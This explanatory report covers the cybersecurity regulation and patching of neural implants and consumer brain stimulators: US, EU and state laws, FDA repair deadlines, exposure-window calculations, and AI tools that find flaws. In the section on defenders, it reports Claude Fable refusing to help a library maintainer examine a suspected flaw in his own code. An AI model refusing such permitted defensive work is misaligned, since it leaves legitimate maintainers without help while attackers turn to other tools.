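The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers, whether or not their products are medical devices. In 2017 it sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, over security weaknesses, including hard-coded credentials. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose sensitive data had been exposed. D-Link settled the rest of the case in 2019 and agreed to run a security program with outside assessments.

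That ruling would make an unfairness case against a stimulator maker difficult, because no victim is known. A deception case needs a misleading statement instead, so it is easier to bring against a company that has advertised its product as safe or secure. The FTC usually acts after a product is on sale, so its enforcement can't replace a check before sale.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous products, but FDA notes that the commission generally has no authority over medical devices. This leaves a gap for wellness stimulators, because the commission's authority depends on whether a product is a medical device, and FDA chooses not to examine that question for products it considers low risk. The two agencies can consult each other about doubtful cases, but FDA's policy does not require them to.

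California has a more direct rule, which since 2020 has required makers of connected devices, including those with only a Bluetooth address, to give them reasonable security features. A preset password that works from outside the local network must either be unique to each unit or be replaced by the user before first use. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so an owner can't use it to make a company fix a flaw.

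### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for nearly all connected products. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must protect products against unauthorized access and keep a software bill of materials. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The law covers a maker's server if the product needs it to work, so it would apply to a mistake like the sleep mask's shared login. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

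The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products that reach the market earlier are exempt from them unless the maker later makes a substantial change. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including flaws in older products, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty wouldn't cover Pulsetto's hidden commands, because nobody is known to have used them in an attack.

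European radio rules fill part of the gap until December 2027. Since August 2025, they have required many connected and wearable products to protect networks, personal data and payments. These requirements don't directly cover an attacker changing the strength of the electrical current a device delivers.

The act excludes products that fall under the Medical Device Regulation, including the class III brain stimulators with no medical purpose. This spares makers from two overlapping reviews. Oddly, it also means that a meditation headset will have an explicit legal minimum for security updates and a mandatory list of software components, while the regulation that covers brain implants has neither.

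| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| EEG headset for meditation | Usually left alone under the wellness policy | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Headset that stimulates the brain through the skull to improve focus | Probably a medical device, since stimulation isn't low risk | Medical Device Regulation, class III |
| Pulsetto stimulator | On sale as a wellness product, but probably fails the risk condition | Probably the Cyber Resilience Act, unless its claims make it a medical device |
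| Recording implant in a clinical trial | FDA permission for the trial and ethics review | Trial rules in the Medical Device Regulation and ethics review |

Even where the act applies, most makers will assess their own products. The act classes wearables that monitor health as "important" products, which need an outside assessor unless the maker follows recognized European standards. Some EEG headsets will probably be in this group, though people could easily disagree about whether meditation counts as health.

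### Implants in clinical trials

In the United States, researchers who want to test an implant that poses a significant risk need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a trial. FDA reviews the implant's design, its materials, and the study plan.

FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends fewer security documents for an IDE than for approval. The set includes a software bill of materials and diagrams of the whole system, the update process and any attack that could harm several patients. It also includes an account of functions that could endanger someone, such as programming the implant, and a consent form that covers security risks. It doesn't include a penetration test report, though FDA can ask for more evidence if it has concerns about participants' safety.

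A shorter list makes sense for an early study, because the design is still changing and few people have the implant, but the participants face the same kinds of attack as later patients. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing an implant only in a secure building doesn't remove the danger, because participants can't take it out when they go home.

An ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. The board decides whether the likely benefits justify the risks, checks that participants can give informed consent, and reviews the study at least once a year. It can require changes or refuse approval.

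Wilkins and colleagues write that most of these boards lack cybersecurity experts and may not realize that an implant carries a risk of hacking as well as the usual risk of leaked data. They cite no survey, so "most" is their judgment, though an informed one, since the group includes staff of WCG Clinical, a company that runs such boards.

The problem they describe is plausible because BCI trials are rare, so a board has little chance to learn from previous ones. The rules let it consult an outside expert, but finding a suitable one can delay the study. A board that can't find one has to rely largely on what the researchers and the maker tell it.

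Even an expert would struggle to give the board a number for the risk. Wilkins and colleagues call attacks on wireless BCIs theoretical, and describe the danger to a participant as significant but very difficult to quantify. The board could ask questions with clearer answers, such as who tested the radio link and whether they worked for the maker, whether a fault in the phone can change the stimulation, and who will call the participants if somebody finds a flaw. It could also ask for new tests at each required annual review.

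The consent form needs the same kind of detail. A general warning that no wireless device is perfectly secure does little to help a participant decide whether to take part. For the woman with the example device, the form could explain that someone who took over her phone might stop the device from speaking for her or make it say words she didn't choose, but couldn't raise the current above the limit set in the implant.

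### Laws on neural data

At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Connecticut's change takes effect in July 2026. Companies covered by these laws must generally either ask permission before collecting or sharing neural data or let people limit its use.

The laws define the data differently. California's covers measurements of the brain and of nerves elsewhere in the body, but not information inferred from other sources. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Colorado's covers the central nervous system and the nerves outside it, but only if a company uses or intends to use the data to identify people, so a headset that only scores its wearer's concentration might fall outside the law.

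These laws often don't cover small companies. California's applies mainly to businesses that have revenue above about $26 million, have data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their income from selling data. A startup with a few thousand headsets in use would probably meet none of these conditions. Connecticut's law, however, now has no such minimum for companies that handle sensitive data.

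No federal law specifically covers neural data. The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use such data and to recommend rules. Even if it passed, binding rules on headset makers would still require further legislation or agency action.

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to take particular care with children and with neurotechnology in the workplace. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on what each country enacts.

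These measures mostly control who may collect brain data and what they may do with it, so they don't stop an attacker who ignores consent rules. Many privacy laws also require companies to take reasonable care of the data they hold, and a regulator might use that duty against a headset maker that left out encryption. But a duty to protect data may not cover the current that a stimulator delivers.

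An attacker can use Pulsetto's hidden commands, for example, without reading any nerve signals. A company could therefore obey every neural data law in the country and still sell a stimulator that accepts commands from strangers. Excellent authentication also wouldn't stop a headset from sending its wearer's recordings to an advertiser. Privacy and tampering need separate rules, and legislatures shouldn't assume that a neural data law covers tampering.

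### Whether security rules should be wider

The best argument for wider mandatory rules is that buyers can't protect themselves. A shopper can't tell whether a stimulator checks who is sending it commands. If the maker ignores a report of a flaw, as happened with Pulsetto according to Lutra Security's record, the owner can only stop using the product. A binding rule would give a regulator grounds to demand a fix or a recall.

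The harm is also the same whether an attacker overrides the safety limit on a stimulator sold for depression or one sold for relaxation. *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* (Antal, 2025) explains that the EU extended its device rules to non-medical stimulators because they had been unregulated despite posing the same risks as medical ones.

Small makers can fairly object that, as with implants, the cost per customer would be highest for companies that sell few devices. Some would leave the market, and others might sell from abroad and ignore the rule. The Cyber Resilience Act partly allows for this by letting small companies file simpler documents.

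Regulators can also get the rules wrong. A neuroscience company complained that the European Commission had used outdated evidence to put non-medical brain stimulators in class III. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* found that the Commission had relied only on sources supplied by six member states, mostly from 2013 and 2014, without checking whether they reflected current research. The Commission had also asked for public comments during the summer holidays and received only 21 responses. By the company's count, just four concerned brain stimulation.

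The Ombudsman didn't decide whether class III was the right classification. But the company reported that ethics boards and the organizations that assess medical devices had begun to cite the regulation's list of risks against medical and research uses, which the regulation wasn't meant to cover. A poorly supported security rule for consumer headsets could slow research in the same way.

Delaying an implant trial matters more than delaying the sale of a consumer headset, because many people with ALS live only two to five years after their symptoms begin. A three-month search for a security expert could use up a noticeable part of the time in which a speech implant would help them, and some would become too ill to take part. Funders could avoid much of this delay by paying for a few experts whom any ethics board could consult, and the boards could start from the documents that the FDA already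 receives.

For consumer products, a short list of requirements would provide most of the benefit. Every product that stimulates the body should authenticate commands, use different credentials for each unit, and have no hidden functions that can override its limits. Its maker should be required to respond to reports of flaws. These measures are inexpensive if engineers include them from the start, and they would have prevented the flaws in both home stimulators. Full clinical and security reviews could then be reserved for products whose possible harm justifies the cost.

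## Testing and patching devices throughout their service life

Even an implant that passes every check before surgery will probably contain undiscovered flaws. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) acknowledges that no medical device can be completely secure, and recommends that manufacturers keep looking for flaws and fixing them after sale.

### From discovery to repair

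FDA recommends security testing early in development, when it can prevent a redesign, and at regular intervals after release, such as once a year. With annual testing, a new flaw can go undetected for up to twelve months, so a maker with automated tools should also run them on every change to the code.

Outside researchers find flaws that a manufacturer's own staff miss. In August 2025, Medtronic brought a test copy of its CareLink Network, the website doctors use to monitor patients with heart implants, to the hacker conference DEF CON. Medtronic (2025) reports that researchers there found four flaws that could have let an attacker identify users, work out passwords and view user information. The company fixed the flaws on its own servers that December, so patients and clinics had nothing to install.

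A flaw in the example implant's radio software would take more work:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately, and the maker reproduces it.
2. The maker checks which firmware versions have the flaw and whether its other products share it.
3. Engineers write a fix.
4. The maker validates the fix by showing that it closes the flaw and that the implant still treats the patient properly. The tests should include a low battery and a radio link that drops halfway through the update.
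5. The maker releases the update and publishes an advisory, usually with CISA.
6. Clinics install the update from their tablets, one patient at a time.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability keeps the details secret until a fix is ready. A post that skybrian quotes on a link blog gives 90 days as a common limit.

FDA recommends that makers track how long they take to produce a patch and how long the patch takes to reach every device in use. The second step often takes longer. Hodson (2026) reports in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Security teams are short of staff, and clinicians delay updates because they fear disrupting care. The average covers hospital equipment such as scanners, not implants, but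 the example device's clinic tablets could face the same delay.

### Searching the code before an attacker does

A device maker starts with advantages over an attacker. It has the source code, the design documents and spare implants to test, and it can look for flaws before the product goes on sale. It can also use the same kind of AI tools that Geller reported helped Forescout find 99 flaws in 90 hours.

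Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, believes that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that deciding which possible flaws are real is now harder than finding them. Suppose a tool flags 300 possible flaws in the example implant and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. A maker that budgets only for the tool will end up with a list that it can't use and that an intruder could steal.

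Reports from outsiders need the same checking. According to Willison (2026), the maintainer of rclone, a file-transfer program, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, about 240 times the earlier monthly rate. Roughly three-quarters of the reports contained something worth examining, so the maintainer couldn't safely ignore them.

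Some AI companies reserve their strongest tools for defenders they have vetted. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* lists the UK government, Mozilla, Cloudflare and Oracle among Mythos's satisfied users. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt found that Mythos uncovered 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone. Microsoft's engineers couldn't fix bugs as fast as the model found them.

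Defenders outside such programs may get less help than attackers do. Anil Madhavapeddy, a coauthor of the NERVE study, maintains cohttp, a widely available library for building web servers. When he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to examine a suspected flaw in it, the model refused because he wasn't in Project Glasswing. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did the work and found several related problems. A small headset maker could be refused in the same way, while an attacker could start with DeepSeek. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving access to every company with an approved implant, since regulators already know these companies.

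A maker can also scan its code with an open model on its own computers, as Madhavapeddy has done with his own code on a desktop machine. A local model may be weaker than Mythos, but using one keeps the source code on the maker's computers.

### Whether a rumor is enough

Drawing on his experience with cohttp, Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that an attacker no longer needs the details of a flaw, because an AI agent that knows roughly where to look can find them. His own agent produced a working exploit in under a minute. He then publicly posted a proposed fix for colleagues to review, and within about ten minutes his web server received attempts to exploit the flaw.

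The ten-minute timing is weaker evidence than the exploit, because automated scanners constantly try this common type of flaw on web servers and some of the requests might have come anyway. The exploit shows directly how little information an agent needs. Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their public descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. A rumor contains less information than a full description, but models have also improved greatly since GPT-4.

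This weakens embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho, 2026) describes a case from May 2026, when Linux developers corrected a serious flaw in public code while keeping its importance secret. An outsider noticed the change, worked out the flaw and published an exploit five days before the embargo was due to end. Willy (2026), a software maintainer, argues on a security mailing list that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while others find the same flaw. He instead releases fixes quickly, with few details.

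Outsiders usually can't watch implant firmware being developed, as they can with Linux, but they can watch the development of the open-source components inside it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where developers have fixed a flaw in a project's newest code but not in a released version that people still use. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. An implant built on an old release could therefore have a publicly visible flaw that isn't listed in any advisory.

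A short embargo still makes sense for an implant if the maker is actively preparing a fix, because patients can't protect themselves with technical details. But the maker should warn patients as soon as they can do something useful, such as turning off remote programming. The first advisory should identify the affected versions and the protective steps, and leave out details that only help someone reproduce the flaw. Hospitals shouldn't wait for a CVE number before acting. According to Willison, rclone's maintainer now waits three to four weeks for one, up from two or three days.

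According to a Google figure that Madhavapeddy cites, the first attack on a flaw came an average of about 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, and now comes seven days before it. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, most of them in software they could reach over the internet. It is a reasonable warning for the example device's server, but a poor prediction for its implant, which an attacker has to approach in person.

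Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, complains that publicity about flaws too impractical for mass attacks is tiring defenders, who may respond more slowly when a dangerous one appears. Implant flaws should not be judged by whether they allow mass attacks, since a flaw that helps a stalker reach one person can still be serious. But the concern about fatigue applies strongly to patients, because someone who receives frightening letters every month may stop reading them or switch off a treatment they need.

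### Deadlines after sale

The FDA sorts security flaws by whether the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptable ("controlled") or unacceptable ("uncontrolled"). The manufacturer judges this from how easily someone could exploit the flaw, how badly a patient could be hurt (from temporary discomfort to death), and what protections are already in place. For example, an open communication port is a controlled risk if the device rejects unauthorized firmware and an uncontrolled risk if it doesn't.

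For an uncontrolled risk, FDA gives two time targets, both counted from the day the maker learns of the flaw:

- Within 30 days, the maker should tell users about the flaw, identify temporary protections and have a plan for the repair.
- Within 60 days, it should fix the flaw, validate the fix and distribute it.

The guidance isn't binding, but makers have an incentive to meet these targets. A maker normally has to report to FDA when it corrects an uncontrolled risk. The agency doesn't intend to enforce that duty if the maker meets both targets, knows of no death or serious injury from the flaw, and belongs to a group that shares information about threats. In one of FDA's examples, a hard-coded password lets strangers reprogram an implant. The maker distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report the fix because the company doesn't belong to such a group.

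Section 524B legally requires makers of newer devices to fix critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. They must fix other unacceptable flaws on a reasonable regular schedule, but the law does not specify a number of days in either case.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets deadlines for reporting but not for repair. A maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly became seriously worse, or within two if there is a serious threat to public health. It must also tell the authorities about safety corrections and warn users. It is debatable whether an unexploited flaw counts as an incident, so a European patient may have to wait until the maker decides that a correction is necessary. For headsets, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a warning about an exploited flaw within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours,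 and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

FDA's targets date from 2016. In 2018 and 2019, attackers still needed an average of 63 days after a patch came out, which suggests that a patient was usually safe if the maker released a patch on day 60 and the clinic installed it a month later. Attackers are now fast enough that a month's delay no longer leaves any margin.

### The exposure window

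A patient is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day something blocks it:

exposure = day of protection − day of exploit,

or zero if the protection comes first. Suppose the maker of the example device learns of a flaw on the day it becomes public, meets FDA's 60-day target, and a clinic installs the patch on day 90. If an exploit appears on day 30, the patient is exposed for 60 days. If it appears on day 2, she is exposed for 88. The table also includes an exploit that attackers had a week before disclosure.

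| Protection | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 2 | Exploit 7 days before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on day 90 | 60 days | 88 days | 97 days |
| Patch on day 14 | 0 | 12 days | 21 days |
| Network block on day 5, patch on day 90 | 0 | 3 days | 12 days |
| Vulnerable feature off on day 1, patch on day 90 | 0 | 0 | 8 days |

Temporary measures help more than a faster patch here because the maker can apply them sooner. The third row counts only attacks that have to cross the network. If the flaw were in the implant's radio link, blocking remote sessions at the server would not stop an attacker standing nearby, and that exposure would still last 88 days. Turning off a feature works only if the implant itself stops accepting the commands, not if the app just hides the button.

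The slowest installations also matter more than the average suggests. Suppose an exploit appears on day 2, and 1,400 of the 2,000 patients get the patch on day 14 and the other 600 on day 90. The first group contributes 1,400 × 12 = 16,800 patient-days of exposure and the second 600 × 88 = 52,800, so 30% of the patients account for about three-quarters of the exposure. Once the first 1,400 patients have the patch, the maker would do more good by calling the other 600 than by releasing the next patch a day sooner.

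### Who gains when software changes slowly

Because AI shortens only part of a repair, it helps attackers more than defenders once a device is in use. Suppose a patch takes 90 days, with 10 to write the fix, 50 to validate it and 30 to install it. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the patch arrives on day 81. If attackers use the same tools to cut their work from 30 days to two, the device is exposed for 79 days instead of 60.

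Before release, the maker has the advantage over attackers. A flaw that the maker finds and fixes before the first surgery exposes nobody, and no attacker has yet studied the finished product. The maker keeps part of this advantage with servers, which it can repair without visiting anyone. Even there, Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, found uneven progress, with many companies still taking weeks or months to patch.

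A device maker should spend most of its AI budget on searching implant firmware before release, and put features that will change often on the phone or the server. It can also shorten validation by automating the tests in advance, so engineers can run thousands of them overnight when a fix is ready. Tests that involve a patient's response to treatment will still take time.

### Updates that could interrupt treatment

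An implant may have to restart to install new firmware, and a failed update could leave it unable to stimulate or record. Keeping the old version in memory, as described earlier, guards against many failures. For patients who react badly to a loss of stimulation, a clinic can also install the update with a doctor present and a spare programming device in the room.

Makers often release an update to a few patients first, but a small trial can't rule out a substantial failure rate. If none of n patients has a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That is 15% for 20 patients and 1.5% for 200. If 2,000 patients have the implant, a 1.5% rate would mean up to 27 failures among the 1,800 not in the trial. The maker could reasonably continue if a failure only meant installing the update again, but if it meant surgery, the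 maker should keep a temporary protection in place while testing more implants on the bench.

Some of the delay is harder to justify. Medtronic took about 11 months to get from the first automatic updates for its MyCareLink heart monitor to the last, even though the updates could not interrupt anyone's treatment. Although the updates were automatic, patients had to keep the monitor plugged in and connected to the internet to receive them.

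### Implants that nobody can update

Some implants have no way to accept new firmware, or too little memory for a fix. Others could accept a fix, but the maker never releases one, as happened with some heart devices that use the Conexus protocol. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers, an innovation manager at KU Leuven, recommends changing everything around such devices instead.

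If the example implant had a permanent flaw, its maker could still change the tablet, the phone app and the server. The maker could stop relaying remote programming sessions, issue new tablets that accept only a doctor's card, and have the app warn the patient when her settings change. Preuveneers argues that a phone should no longer be treated as a trusted device, because it runs dozens of other companies' apps. The maker could therefore remove the app's ability to switch stimulation programs and give the patient a small separate remote control instead.

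None of this would stop an attacker who sent commands straight to the implant by radio. Only a defense on the radio link itself, such as Gollakota and colleagues' jamming shield, could do that.

Surgeons can sometimes remove a flaw that nobody can patch by replacing the hardware. When a stimulator has a non-rechargeable battery, they routinely replace its pulse generator, usually without touching the electrodes in the brain. If the battery lasts four years, patients will be an average of two years from their next replacement when a flaw is discovered, and the new generator can have corrected hardware. A maker that learns of such a flaw should immediately stop supplying the old model for these operations. Replacing the generator early makes sense only for patients at unusual risk, since every operation carries a chance of infection.

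### Makers that do not answer and makers that close

When a maker ignores a report, as Pulsetto did, the researcher can take it to CISA, which may publish the flaw even if there is no fix. Publication gives attackers information, but it is often the only way to warn owners, and the argument for silence is weaker if an attacker's agent can find the flaw anyway. Owners of a wellness stimulator can stop using it, but people with an implant need a regulator to act. FDA warns that it may treat a device as violating the law if an uncontrolled risk is not fixed.

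A maker that closes can't respond to a report or an order. Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II, which gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which drove electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants. Second Sight stopped making them in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020, when it nearly ran out of money. Patients could no longer get repairs or spare parts from the company, and some lost their artificial vision when the equipment failed. The company later merged with a drug-implant business.

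No attacker was involved, and nobody has reported a security flaw that harmed these patients. But if a researcher had found a flaw in 2021, almost nobody would have been available to write a patch, test it or tell patients about it.

The FDA expects makers to plan in advance how they will hand over security risks when support ends, and to explain that these risks will probably grow. A hospital can manage some of them by isolating old equipment, but a patient can't maintain her own implant's firmware. Since 2025, EU law has generally required makers to give six months' notice before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients, but the rule doesn't cover software support.

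Makers can prepare by depositing the source code, test equipment and programmer software with an independent organization. The deposit must include a way to sign updates, because the signature check that blocks attackers would also block a volunteer's good patch. To make this signing ability harder to steal, the maker could require two organizations to approve each signature. The engineers must also be paid, and a small team costing $200,000 a year would need $2 million for ten years, or $1,000 for each of the example device's 2,000 patients. That would be a small part of an implant's price if collected at the time of surgery. For a device with 50 patients, it would be $40,000 each, so public funders might have to pay.

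### What hospitals and patients can check

Before buying a device, a hospital can ask the maker for its average time to produce a patch, the share of devices running the latest version, and the date when support ends. Once patients have the device, the hospital needs an up-to-date list of who has which model and firmware version so that it can tell which patients an advisory affects. It should also know whom to call at the maker on a weekend, and which features it can turn off without affecting treatment.

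Security rules have to fit clinical work, or staff will get around them. Preuveneers notes that ward computers often stay logged in all shift so that staff can open records in an emergency. A programmer that unlocks with a tap of a doctor's card and locks again after a few minutes is more likely to stay secure than one that requires a long password each time.

Patients can do less, but they can still help by keeping the phone and its app updated, leaving a home monitor plugged in, and accepting replacement equipment only from the clinic or the maker. They can also carry a card with the implant's model and ask at each visit whether its firmware is current.

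Stopping treatment is usually the wrong response to a newly published flaw. Suppose 2,000 people use a stimulator, and switching it off would cause a serious relapse in one in 20. If they all switched it off, about 100 would relapse. If an attack would do as much harm as a relapse, leaving the stimulators on would be worse only if attackers were likely to reach more than 100 patients before the patch arrived. No attack on a patient's neural implant has been confirmed. The balance would be different for someone with a violent partner, or for the owner of a relaxation headset, who would lose little by not using it. FDA applies the same reasoning to manufacturers, whose temporary protections shouldn't create more risk than the flaw. A patient who hears about a flaw should therefore call the clinic before turning off the device.
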